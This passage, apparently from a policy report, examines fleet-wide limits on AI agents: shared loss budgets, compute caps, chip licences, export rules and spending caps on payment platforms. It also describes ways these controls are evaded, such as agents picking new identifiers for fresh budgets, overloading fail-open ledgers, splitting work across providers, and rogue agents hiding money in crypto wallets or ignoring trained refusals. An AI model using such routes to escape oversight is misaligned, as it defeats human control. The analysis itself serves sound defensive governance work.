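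A simulation in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) had a similar result. When several firms trained trading agents on overlapping data, the correlation between their positions was about the same in calm and stressed markets. The risk that they would suffer large losses together rose from 39.2% to 79.3%.

The software could raise its prices when it detects a burst, but it has to do so almost at once. With a five-step delay in a fifty-step burst, the fleet still overdrew the budget in 39% of runs, and with a ten-step delay, detection made no difference.

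A quantile also leaves out rare disasters. If an action has a 4% chance of losing $1 million and otherwise loses nothing, its 95th-percentile loss is zero. Agents could take it a hundred times without using any budget, but the chance of at least one $1 million loss would be about 98%. Mohammadi chose the quantile because operators already know it and simulating it takes little computation, and mentions *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases, as an alternative. For the same action, the average over the worst 5% of cases is $800,000. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) uses a shared budget for rare, extreme losses across the steps of one agent's workflow, and its method outperformed eleven others on three benchmarks. Nobody seems to have tried this across a fleet. For agents that can do serious damage, a measure of extreme losses seems better than a quantile,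 although it requires estimating losses that may never have happened.

### Evidence for shared triggers

The budget is worthwhile only if many agents take irreversible actions at the same time. The main evidence comes from Mohammadi's study of recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo. In those runs, 22% of the agents' tool calls affected the outside world, for example by paying, deleting or sending. Each agent made few such calls, mostly near the end of its task, so large bursts would have to come from many agents acting at the same time.

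Mohammadi looked for that in the 165 τ-bench tasks that agents had attempted at least three times, treating the attempts at each task as a small fleet. The agents' choices agreed far more often than they did after a random reshuffling of tasks and actions. This is a weak test, because agents that receive the same refund request ought to do the same thing. The AgentDojo runs are closer to a real fleet because the agents had different jobs. The 84% average agreement there comes from 35 planted instructions with at least twenty runs each. The study supports the assumption that agents act together, but it doesn't test whether recovery gets worse when they do, because neither collection records what anyone lost or recovered.

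Experiments on financial decisions give mixed results. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee, who gave language models a classic test of herding that finance professionals had taken earlier. The models followed their private information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for the professionals, and they copied the crowd less often. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow each other when doing so was profitable. A company would probably give its purchasing or trading agents similar instructions.

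Agents can also move together without copying anyone. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven models 64 simulated market situations and measured how far each model's trades departed from a simple response to mispricing. If each agent's departures have variance σ² and the average correlation between agents is ρ, the variance of the average over N agents is

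(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as the fleet grows. In the paper's data, averaging over any number of models could remove only about half the variance. More capable models were more strongly correlated, and whether two models came from the same developer made no significant difference. The comparison covers just 21 pairs drawn from seven models, so it is suggestive at best.

In another simulation, Ross and colleagues gave every trading agent the same misleading commentary about an asset's value. In markets with only AI traders, the gap between price and true value grew to five to seven times the gap in markets with only random traders. With neutral commentary, the same models had brought prices closer to the true value. A shared budget would apply equally in both situations, so it would restrict the useful burst of trading along with the harmful one.

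If the finding about developers holds up, it is another reason to doubt that a budget should cover only one model, because agents built on a rival's model would compete for the same refunds.

### From one customer to a whole model

The largest unit in Mohammadi's design is one customer. Mohammadi doesn't propose extending it to a whole model, which would mean adding a fourth ledger above the customer's, run by the developer, and refusing any action that would exceed that ledger's budget.

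Stockbrokers already work under a rule of this kind. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2011) requires their controls to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. The SEC (2013), the US markets regulator, brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital. In August 2012, a faulty program at the firm sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Its risk controls could not stop orders once the firm had passed its overall threshold, and they were not linked to the account that received the trades. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent staff 97 emails pointing to the error, but nobody acted on them.

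An AI developer often can't tell what happened after its model asked for an action, whereas a broker sees every trade and can value it in dollars within seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that only 0.8% of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If that is right, a developer could let most actions count little or not at all against the budget. But Anthropic's own model classified the calls, one at a time, and the company could not tell whether the trades its model ordered took place. It also could not reliably connect separate requests into one agent's session, which it would need to do to recognise a large order split into pieces.

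Without that information, the rule of deducting the highest matching amount for unknown actions would use up the budget very quickly. Customers' tools could instead report each action and its outcome to the developer. Many customers would object, because the reports would reveal what they buy, from whom and on what terms.

The size of the budget is another problem. Suppose that 100,000 customers each tolerate losses of $250,000. A model-wide budget equal to the sum, $25 billion, would never block anything that the customers' own budgets allowed. Even a tenth of that, $2.5 billion, is far more than almost any single action would use. In Chen's tests with database agents, none of the 360 recorded runs would have deleted a table with budgets up to 6,250 units. At 6,500 units, just above the amount needed for one deletion, 53% of them would have, and the average loss was close to what it was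 with no control. A budget large enough for a popular model could therefore guard against many moderate losses at once, but it would need separate limits on single actions to stop one very large loss.

Customers would also compete with each other for the same budget. In Mohammadi's simulation, one misbehaving workflow cut another that was working properly to 48% of its normal work. Limiting each workflow to 60% of the customer's budget raised that to 89%. A manager can settle such conflicts within one company, but with a budget shared across a developer's customers, a hospital's agents might have to stop because a retailer's agents had used it up reacting to a price alert. An attacker could cause this on purpose by opening accounts and using up the budget.

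Insurers have the most experience in pricing losses, and they are wary of AI failures that could cause many losses at once. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Their conditions for ordinary insurance include independent losses and a bounded maximum loss. They conclude that the clearest new problem is the failure of one widely used model, because it could cause losses at many insured companies at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a single $400 million loss but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI related risks from corporate policies*. A report by AIUC, a company that sells insurance for AI agents, puts the direct losses from a severe event at around $100 billion. Rosanes points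 out in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that this is a scenario rather than a forecast, and critics note that AIUC has a commercial interest in it.

### Harms without a common price

The simulation measured every loss in dollars, but a model's customers could also suffer leaked medical records, a hospital system that stops working, or a ruined reputation. For these harms Mohammadi suggests, but did not test, a separate charge and limit for each kind, with the software refusing any action that would break one of the limits. This avoids deciding how many dollars a medical record is worth, but someone still has to decide how many leaked records are acceptable in a day.

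The harm from leaks doesn't add up the way purchases do, because the first agent to publish a secret does nearly all the damage. Reading a file does no harm in itself, but it makes a later leak possible. Chen deducts nothing from the budget for reading, keeps a separate count of what agents read, and leaves for later work the question of how much to deduct for a loss of privacy.

Promises to outsiders are also difficult because the company can't withdraw on its own once an agent has filed a legal document or committed it to a supplier. Chen writes that nobody can price such a reversal "at any budget", and by default the software passes these actions to a person. In the refund simulation, however, agents could carry them out as soon as the budget was large enough. If the reversal can't be priced, a larger budget shouldn't allow the action, and the operator needs to ban it or require a person's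 approval each time.

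## Capping the computing power a model runs on

Computing power, or *compute*, is the easiest part of a model's footprint to total because it only has to be counted, whereas pricing a purchase or a leaked record requires estimating the damage. Every instance needs chips to run, and the companies that serve models already count the tokens in every request for billing. However, nobody can tell from the total what the agents did.

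### From tokens to agents

If a model's servers produce R tokens a second and each working agent produces r, the number of agents working at once is

N = R / r.

Servers that generate 100 million tokens a second can run one million agents at 100 tokens a second each. At 35 tokens a second, the speed Epoch AI assumes, the same servers would support 2.9 million agents, and at 1,000 tokens a second only 100,000. Agents also spend time waiting for programs and websites to respond, and if they wait half the time, twice as many can be open at once.

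A cap on computing power limits the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so the operator can run fewer copies faster or more copies slower. A cap on the number of copies alone would ignore speed. A million copies thinking at fifty times human speed, as AI 2027 projects, would use about as much of a token budget as fifty million copies thinking at human speed.

Counting chips gives a rougher estimate of how many instances are running. In late 2025, OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents and used half of them for research. The other half ran perhaps 6 million instances, or about seven per chip. This ratio could easily be off by a factor of a few, because the token and chip figures come from different months and larger models fit fewer instances on a chip. It is still useful for converting a limit on chips into an approximate number of agents.

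Floating-point operations (*FLOP*) are the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes a FLOP cap, which limits the total operations somebody may use in a period, from a hardware cap, which limits the capacity of their chips. Applied to agents, a hardware cap limits how many can run at once, but the owner can run them continuously. A monthly FLOP cap limits their total work, but the owner can use it all in one burst.

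### Limits set by whoever serves the model

The provider of a hosted model can check an account's recent use before running a program's request. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. All four companies count the tokens each request uses, including those the model uses to reason before it answers, and limit how fast each customer can use tokens.

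In May 2026, customers on Anthropic's Tier 1 could send 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. Tier 4 customers could send 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens a minute. That many requests would support about 670 agents each sending one every ten seconds, or fewer if each request contains a lot of text. When a customer exceeds a limit, the server returns an error and the software can try again later. These limits slow a customer's agents down, but a Tier 4 customer could still send up to about 5.3 trillion input tokens in a year.

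A customer can get around a per-account cap by opening more accounts. Ansari judges rate limits to be at least partly effective against every adversary they apply to, including a state that runs the model itself. These ratings are one researcher's judgments. A second person rechecked seven of the paper's twenty mechanisms, but only for how ready they were to use.

Each limit Ansari lists applies to a single caller, such as an organisation, a user or an access key. A provider could build a deployment-wide cap from the same counters by adding every customer's tokens to one total and refusing requests once the total reached B. Outsiders would then have to trust a count kept by a company that earns money on every token. Special hardware can produce a signed record of which model it ran, but none of the four providers offered this for its hosted models. Ansari thinks the providers could adapt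 existing equipment within two or three years if a regulator required it.

Providers also set limits to save chips and money. In 2026 Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their flat-rate plans with outside agent tools such as OpenClaw, which can run agents around the clock. Boris Cherny of Anthropic said the subscriptions "weren't built for the usage patterns of these third-party tools", according to Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed*. Customers could still run the same agents on the same models if they paid by use. Anthropic later let subscribers use outside tools again, with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*.

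A customer can get past a limit like that by paying more, and the provider has an incentive to relax it when new chips arrive. A safety cap would have to refuse customers who were willing to pay, and it would matter most when chips were plentiful. High prices are a poor substitute for a cap because companies may buy far more than they planned. Axios reported that ServiceNow and Uber had already used up their token budgets for the year.

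### Identity checks and reporting by cloud companies

A company that rents out chips knows who is paying, how many chips they rent and for how long. Ansari credits Egan and Heim with proposing that the US government require such companies to verify the identity of customers who develop advanced AI, much as banks verify their customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expanded the idea, proposing that cloud companies also keep records, verify what customers report and help enforce the rules.

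These proposals suited training, in which a few large customers rent thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model instead involves a huge number of small requests, many from other programs. The cloud company may not know which model its customer is running, so it can limit a customer's chips more easily than a model's agents.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) suggests that cloud companies could track when someone uses more compute to run a model than its developer used to train it, by a set margin. It concedes that this would be more intrusive than watching for large training runs, because cloud companies would have to learn what their customers were using the chips for.

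If the count included all of a model's customers, a popular model would reach that point quickly. Suppose that training took 10²⁶ operations and that the model uses 100 billion of its weights for each token. Producing a token takes about two operations per weight, or 2 × 10¹¹. At 100 million tokens a second, the time needed to match the training compute is

10²⁶ / (2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁸) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds,

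or about 58 days. A threshold like this could show a regulator which models people use heavily, but it would be far too low as a cap.

Customers can avoid a cloud company's checks by splitting their work among several companies, renting through an intermediary or buying their own chips. Some networks also spread a single request across many owners' machines. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says the heaviest uses may need the cloud, where providers can check customers' identities. But it also describes a shift toward local machines as developers get better at *distillation* (training a small model to imitate a larger one). Copies made from downloaded or stolen weights can run outside the cloud altogether.

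### The US rule on remote access to chips

Until November 2026, US export controls restricted which advanced AI chips Chinese companies could buy but let them rent the same chips abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, concluded in 2009 that they did not cover cloud computing and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Companies such as Megaspeed built data centres in Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology companies. A new rule is intended mainly to shut down that business, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

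The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use their chips to provide a significant amount of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The bureau decides each application separately. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

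According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a US government measure of chip capacity, at one data centre or across several linked ones. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At seven instances per chip, those could run about 5,000 agents, more than four times the number that used the message board in July.

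Chip exporters and data centres must do the checking, including finding out who owns their customers. A customer could try to hide its ownership. It could also rent just under the threshold from each of several unlinked data centres. Per-agent limits have the same weakness, since each additional agent gets its own allowance.

The rule also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies based in the US are exempt from that requirement as long as they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The reports might help the government keep track of chips, but they don't limit how many agents those companies run.

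The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the rule by citing the danger of foreign companies "training or running" advanced models. The reference to running models is unusual. Ansari found that the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a since-revoked US executive order and Britain's emerging code count only training. But the bureau's rule depends on where a customer has its headquarters, so an American developer can run as many agents as its chips allow. A data centre with a licence can also serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

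### Licences built into chips

A chip could enforce a limit itself. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) sets out a detailed design for *offline licensing*, which Aarne and colleagues and Kulp and colleagues had proposed. The design lets a chip check its licence without a connection to the regulator.

A licence is a small file containing the chip's identifier, a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs it cryptographically. When the chip starts, it checks that the signature is genuine, that the identifier is its own and that the serial number is higher than that of any licence it has used. It then records the serial number and adds the allowance to a meter, which counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip stops computing until it has another licence.

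Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip that runs at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up the licence in just under a week. A regulator could stop a model's agents by withholding new licences, but the agents could keep running for up to a week, or longer if the owner had saved up licences. Petrie suggests that regulators demand proof that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more.

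Shorter licences would make it possible to stop a chip sooner, but the chip has to record which ones it has used, in memory that its owner can't rewrite. Petrie proposes using spare fuses, which the chip can burn only once, and guesses there might be tens or hundreds. If each licence burned one fuse, a chip with a hundred fuses could run on one-week licences for less than two years. The chip could instead request new permission from the regulator each time, but that would make the system more complicated.

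An attacker might load older control software that lacks the check, copy one chip's identifier onto thousands of others, or tamper with the wires that carry the meter's readings. The worst case is probably the theft of the regulator's signing key, since the thief could then issue any number of licences. Petrie thinks physical attacks would be hard to carry out reliably on thousands of chips. In 2024, Petrie estimated that existing chips could get a first version through a software update within a year, and that a stronger version built into new chips would take two to four years.

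Later papers extended the idea. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that may run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down when their licences expire. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that governments or international bodies could use licences to pause AI development, but warns that well-resourced attackers might be able to tamper with licensing schemes that rely on software updates.

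Petrie designed the licences to switch chips on or off. Since the allowances add up across chips, a regulator could also use the licences to cap a company's total chip use by limiting how many it issued. But clock cycles only measure time. They don't show which model a chip is working on, or whether it is running or training that model, so the cap would cover everything the company did with its chips. To cap one model, somebody would still have to count that model's use on the servers.

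### Treaties that would limit running models

The proposal closest to a worldwide limit on running agents comes from Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), Aguirre warned that AI systems could work hundreds of times faster than people and form groups larger and more effective than any group of humans. The proposal would cap both the compute that goes into a model and how fast an AI system can compute when it runs, for example at 10²⁷ operations for training and 10²⁰ operations a second for running.

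An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the limit on running the model equals the full capacity of about 100,000 H100s. That is enough for roughly 700,000 agents at seven per chip. OpenAI had access to about 17 times as much capacity at the end of 2025.

However, OpenAI might not have exceeded the limit, because Aguirre applies it to a system of connected networks and software. Two customers whose agents never interact would seem to have two systems, each with its own limit. A good argument for this boundary is that connected agents can pool their work. But applying the limit this way requires knowing which agents are connected, and OpenAI launched its July agents separately before they connected themselves.

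*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concentrates on training. Members of the proposed agreement would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². They would also monitor chips, first to determine whether each is running an existing model or training a new one. If monitors could tell the difference, they would have part of what they would need to measure compliance with a cap on the computing power used to run models.

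Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, explains why it is hard to include the compute used to run a model in a training threshold. A training threshold identifies dangerous models, but with this addition, whether it applied would depend on how people used the model. This is less of a problem for a deployment-wide cap, which is meant to limit use. However, the regulator would have to keep measuring compute for as long as the model ran, whereas a training run eventually ends.

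### Whether compute is worth capping

The obvious objection to a compute cap is that compute is a poor measure of harm. A model that produces 100 million tokens a second produces 8.6 trillion a day, but an agent might need only 50 to send a command that shuts down a hospital's computers. A cap low enough to stop that command would also stop nearly everything else the model does.

Compute can also go into one difficult problem instead of many easy ones. According to Ord, using ten times as much compute on a task often improves performance as much as using three to ten times as much for pre-training, the first stage of training. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. Under a cap on the total, a customer could still give one agent a very large amount of compute to plan an attack, as long as other agents used less.

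*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) raises the further problem that agents can store results and use them later. If one agent spends a month finding a flaw in widely used software, another can exploit it the next month with very little computing power, and so use little of a monthly cap. The paper also points out that several parties can work on a problem in parallel, so a limit on any one of them would cover only part of the effort.

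Efficiency gains also loosen any fixed cap. Li's growth figures imply that each unit of computing power did about 1.8 times as much at the end of one year as at the start. A hardware cap that allowed a million agents at the start of that year would have allowed about 1.8 million at the end. A token cap would have held the number of tokens steady, but developers also find ways to get more work from each token. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that distillation can produce models with comparable abilities with much less compute.

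Capping compute would probably not stop these improvements, since *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* finds that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress in AI algorithms dramatically. If efficiency kept improving at the rate Li measured, a regulator would have to lower a hardware cap by a little over 40% a year to hold the number of agents constant. Developers would have good reason to dispute each year's efficiency estimate.

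The best reply to these objections is that compute limits how many agents can run and how fast they can work, even if it can't limit the damage from one action. Ord calls the number of copies a developer can run a key parameter for AI governance, because it affects how much change a new model can bring about on its first day. If each task needs a hundred times as much compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once. A cap would keep the number of copies down even after the developer bought more chips. It would also help people keep up with the agents' work, since fewer or slower agents leave less to review.

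That is a good reason to cap compute if the danger comes from millions of agents acting at once, but a weak one if it comes from smaller groups. A group the size of July's, about 1,200 agents, would make up 0.02% of the 6 million instances OpenAI was running in late 2025, so a cap set anywhere near a popular model's normal use would barely affect it.

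## Capping the money a model's agents can spend

A group of 1,200 agents uses very little of a popular model's computing power but could spend a lot of money. If each agent could place one order of up to $50,000, like the purchasing agents in Mohammadi's simulation, the group could commit up to $60 million in an afternoon.

The term "spending limit" covers two controls. A cap on running costs limits what a customer pays a developer or cloud company to run a model. A cap on purchases limits what the agents pay everyone else, such as shops, suppliers and web hosts. Only a cap on purchases limits the agents' economic power.

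Suppose an agent reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000 to place an order. At $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, the rates Anthropic's gateway software applies to unidentified models, placing the order costs 12.5 cents. A customer with a running-cost cap of $500 a month could pay for 4,000 orders. If each order were for $50,000, they would total $200 million.

### Caps on running costs

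Customers pay by the token, so a cap on running costs also caps compute, and it allows more compute whenever a developer cuts its prices. Baker (2026), in *Google shipped hard monthly spend caps for AI agents*, counts five such caps that vendors added or restored between 18 June and 26 August 2026. OpenAI, for example, restored hard limits to its programming interface on 22 July after removing them earlier in the year. Baker was writing for Torii, a software-management company with an interest in the subject, but the vendors' own documentation describes most of the controls.

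OpenAI customers can choose an alert or a hard limit, according to OpenAI's *Spend limits*. An alert sends a notice but doesn't stop the agents. A hard limit makes requests fail until the next month begins or somebody raises the limit, and the customer can apply it to one project or to all of an organisation's projects together. Alerts can go unanswered, as 97 emails did at Knight Capital, which is a good reason to choose the hard limit.

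Anthropic caps monthly spending for most customers. Its *Rate limits* lists caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000 for the three standard tiers and no cap for the Custom tier. A customer can set a lower limit for the whole organisation or for one workspace within it. The organisation's limit is a shared budget that holds even if the workspace limits add up to more. It also counts usage that a limit on the default workspace can miss, including sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts.

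Google's optional caps are narrower. Each covers one service in one project, according to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, so a company that uses two services in each of ten projects needs twenty caps to cover them all. If someone lifts a cap after it has stopped a service, the cap won't stop that service again that month unless the customer also raises the cap's amount. Google separately limits what a whole billing account can spend on Gemini models. Google's *Billing* lists ceilings from $250 for new paying customers to $100,000 or more in the top tier.

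Cloudflare's gateway passes a customer's requests to models from many developers, so it can count spending across all of them. The customer can also cap spending on a single model. But according to Cloudflare's *Spend limits*, the customer can have the gateway switch to a cheaper model when the first model's budget runs out. The agents then keep working with different weights, so a cap meant to limit their total activity only changes which model they use.

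These controls are designed for managing bills, so they can let spending exceed the limit. Cloudflare records the cost of a request after the model has answered, so a burst of simultaneous requests can briefly exceed the limit. OpenAI and Google also warn of overshoot. A ledger that reserved the money before each request would avoid most of this. If Anthropic's gateway can't reach its spending records within two seconds, it lets the request through by default, although the customer can change that setting. This default is sensible for billing, since a database fault shouldn't stop a company's work. A safety cap would need to block the request by default, or agents could escape the cap by overloading the database.

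### One bucket or many

The scope of a budget matters at least as much as its size. Suppose a Cloudflare customer with fifty agents writes a rule allowing $1,000 a month. If the rule doesn't specify agents, all fifty share the $1,000. If the customer sets the gateway to split the rule by agent, each agent gets its own $1,000 budget, and the total can reach $50,000. The customer's software attaches the agent's identifier to each request, so an agent that could choose its own identifier could also give itself a new budget.

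On Anthropic's gateway, an administrator can set an "organization" cap of $500 a month. Despite its name, this is a default for each developer in the organisation, "not a shared pool", so 200 developers could spend $100,000 a month under it. Group limits on the company's Enterprise plan work the same way, according to Anthropic's *Spend Limits API*.

Anthropic warns that without limits on each developer, one runaway fleet of agents could spend everything the organisation has committed. A developer's cap covers all the agents that developer runs, so a runaway fleet can't use up colleagues' budgets. The cap does much less to limit total spending if every developer's agents become busy in the same week. For Gemini Enterprise, Google Cloud instead multiplies a per-person usage quota by the number of seats and lets anyone in the organisation draw on the resulting pool. This limits the total but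 lets one person's agents use most of it. A customer worried about both problems needs a limit on each person as well as on the total.

### $100 at every provider

On 30 April 2026, Cloudflare (2026) announced a protocol it had designed with Stripe, a payments company, to let agents buy the services they need to build software. An agent can open a Cloudflare account, start a subscription, register a domain name and put a website online. A person must accept the terms of service and may have to grant permission, but can leave the remaining steps to the agent.

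The agent searches a catalogue of services. When it picks one, Stripe vouches for the user's identity and the provider opens an account. Stripe then sends the provider a payment token, which stands in for the user's card, so the agent never sees the card number. By default, the agent can spend at most $100 a month at any one provider.

The limit appears to be firm. Prisma, a database company in the scheme, says Stripe enforces the limit at the token and counts both the subscription and any extra usage charges toward it. If an upgrade costs more than the limit allows, Stripe rejects it before anything changes. Orb, a billing company, says Stripe also refuses charges to a token that has run out. Orb does not then try another payment method, because that would defeat the limit.

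However, each provider has its own token, as the hosting company Render explains, and each token has its own limit. Customers can set what Stripe calls a global limit, but this too applies to each provider separately. In Stripe's own example, a global limit of $100 with three providers allows $300 in total.

Stripe lists more than 60 providers, so its default limits allow total spending of over $6,000 a month. It had 49 providers when Banna announced, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*, that customers could set a different limit for each. Since then, the possible monthly total has risen by more than $1,000 for customers who kept the default limits.

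In this scheme, starting more agents shouldn't raise the spending limit. The limit is tied to the customer's payment method, so all the customer's agents should share the same $100 at a given provider. But the agents can choose providers from the catalogue themselves, and each new provider adds another $100 to the total they can spend.

Stripe advises customers who want to cap their total spending to set a limit for each provider so that the limits add up to the cap. A customer willing to spend $300 across 60 providers would have to allow $5 at each, which may be too little to buy anything useful. Fifty purchasing agents with $5,000 each had the same problem. Stripe could do better because its *projects spend* already shows a customer's monthly total across all providers. To cap that total, Stripe would have to check it before approving each charge and reserve money for usage that providers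 haven't yet billed.

Even that would cover only purchases made through Stripe. Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to play the same role, so a customer with accounts on three such platforms could have three sets of limits. The total for a whole model also grows with the number of customers. If 100,000 customers each ran agents with a ceiling of $6,000 a month, those agents could together spend $600 million each month without breaking any limit.

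The catalogue also includes OpenRouter, which sells access to many developers' models, and companies that rent out computers for agents to work on. An agent with money can therefore buy more computing power, including time on a rival developer's model. The developer of the model it started on would have no record of that use.

### How a payment carries the user's limit

Stripe's scheme covers services for building software. In September 2025, Google announced a protocol for shopping in general, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2). The FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, is now taking over its development. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants to buy two concert tickets for no more than $1,000 as soon as they go on sale, but won't be there to approve the purchase.

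AP2 handles this with *mandates*, digital documents that record what the user has authorised and that nobody can alter without detection. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes a purchase without the user present as follows.

1. The agent drafts two open mandates, one for what it may buy and one for how it may pay. The user approves them on a screen that no language model controls. Both contain the agent's cryptographic key, so another agent can't use them.
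2. When the tickets go on sale, the merchant signs an offer. The agent fills in and signs two closed mandates for that exact purchase.
3. The agent sends the payment mandates to the credential provider, such as a digital wallet, and in some cases to the card network. They compare the purchase with the user's limits and release a payment credential only if it fits.
4. The merchant checks the mandates for what the agent may buy. Its payment processor checks that the credential belongs to this purchase, and the bank that issued the card approves or declines the payment.

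The wallet, the network, the merchant, the processor and the bank can each refuse a payment or send the user a request to confirm it. AP2 treats every agent in the chain as a possible attacker, so the checks on the mandates must run in ordinary code, even if the merchant or wallet uses a language model for other work.

A user who wants repeated purchases can include a budget in an open mandate. Under AP2's *Payment Mandate*, whoever checks a payment adds it to the earlier ones made under the same mandate and refuses it if the sum exceeds the budget. Each mandate has a separate running total, so a user who approves five mandates of $1,000 has allowed $5,000, and spending by two agents with separate mandates isn't combined. But an agent can't approve new mandates for itself, so the total allowed grows more slowly than if each new agent came with its own allowance.

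The count also depends on who keeps it. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. This rule is meant to stop the agent from approving several purchases with the same mandate. A hijacked agent could ignore the rule, so the wallet has to keep a record of the mandates it has already honoured. If the user lets the agent pay through either of two wallets, each wallet would need the other's record of approvals.

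### Adding up payments by model

To cap one model's purchases, someone would have to see many users' payments and know which model made each one. A card network already sees payments from millions of cardholders. But AP2's payment mandate, which must identify the merchant, amount, payment method and associated purchase, has no field for the model. Its optional field for risk information could hold the model's name, but the specification doesn't define how to enter it, so companies might record it differently or leave it out.

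The payment message can include a signal that an agent was involved. If everyone used this signal, a network could total what all agents spent on its cards, but it couldn't separate purchases made by Claude from those made by GPT or Gemini.

Networks might also get the model's name from an agent's registration. Mastercard's Agent Pay programme registers and authenticates agents before they pay, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Unveils Open Standard to Verify AI Agent Transactions*. If that registration included the model, Mastercard could look it up without a new field in every payment. Hadfield and colleagues propose that an agent's registered profile include an "agent bill of materials" listing the models the agent uses, the tests those models have been through and the agent's provider.

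Making a label trustworthy is harder than adding it. Once a popular model's budget ran low, an agent's operator would have a reason to name a different model. The developer could sign a statement that its model had produced the order, but nobody could do that for an open-weight model running on a private machine. Many agents also use more than one model, perhaps an expensive one to plan and a cheap one to fill in forms. The safest rule would count the whole payment against both models' budgets, although this would deduct more in total than the agent had spent.

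Each card network would still see only its own payments, so agents that had used up their model's budget on one network could pay through another. Companies often pay suppliers by invoice and bank transfer, so the fifty purchasing agents' orders might never reach a card network. An agent that typed a card number into an ordinary web shop would also look like a human customer.

For now, a cap on card payments by all agents looks more feasible than a cap on payments by one model's agents. It would be suited to a danger that all agents share, such as a misleading price alert. But it would not single out a model with a hidden fault, and it would restrict careful developers' customers because of how other developers' agents behave.

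### Keeping agents out of payment systems

A cap on purchases leaves agents free to earn and save. Hadfield and colleagues worry that malicious people may tell agents to gather as much financial power as they can, possibly too fast for regulators to follow. They suggest heavily restricting agents' access to payment systems, with compliance checks that agents must pass before making transactions, limits on the kinds of transactions they can make, and procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents.

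None of these measures limits the total money one model's agents may hold. Freezing accounts comes closest to limiting savings, but it works only after somebody has traced the account to a rogue agent. New kinds of company could make that harder. In August 2026, Argentina's Congress was considering a bill to recognise companies that people own but only agents operate. If each company had its own payment limit, an owner could raise the total by founding more companies.

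Hadfield and colleagues warn that if the restrictions they propose are too tight, agents may move to cryptocurrencies, where almost anyone can open an account, nobody has to prove their identity, payments can't be reversed and there is little oversight. An agent shut out of the banks could do informal paid work online and keep its earnings in hidden wallets. Regulators would then know less about its money than they did before the restrictions.

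The two systems already overlap. AP2's published examples include an agent that pays through x402, a protocol for cryptocurrency payments, while no person is present. The user's limits still apply because the purchase goes through mandates. But an agent paying from its own hidden wallet would not need a mandate unless the seller asked for one.

One answer would be to extend banks' identity checks to much more of the economy, but Hadfield and colleagues think this would be burdensome and hard to apply evenly. They would rather start with the models, which developers could fine-tune to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a person has explicitly told them to use it.

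This would cost developers little, and they could begin without waiting for a law. It would probably work on an ordinary agent that chose cryptocurrency because it was convenient, but it is much weaker against the agents that prompted the proposal. A criminal would tell the agent to use cryptocurrency, and anyone with an open-weight model could train the refusal away. A rogue agent is one that doesn't behave as its developer intended, so it might ignore this part of its training too.

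Restrictions on ordinary payments would have to leave room for legitimate purchases. If a cap regularly stopped a company's agents from buying what it needed, the company's staff would have a reason to authorise payments in cryptocurrency, and a well-trained model would comply.

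## Registries of agents

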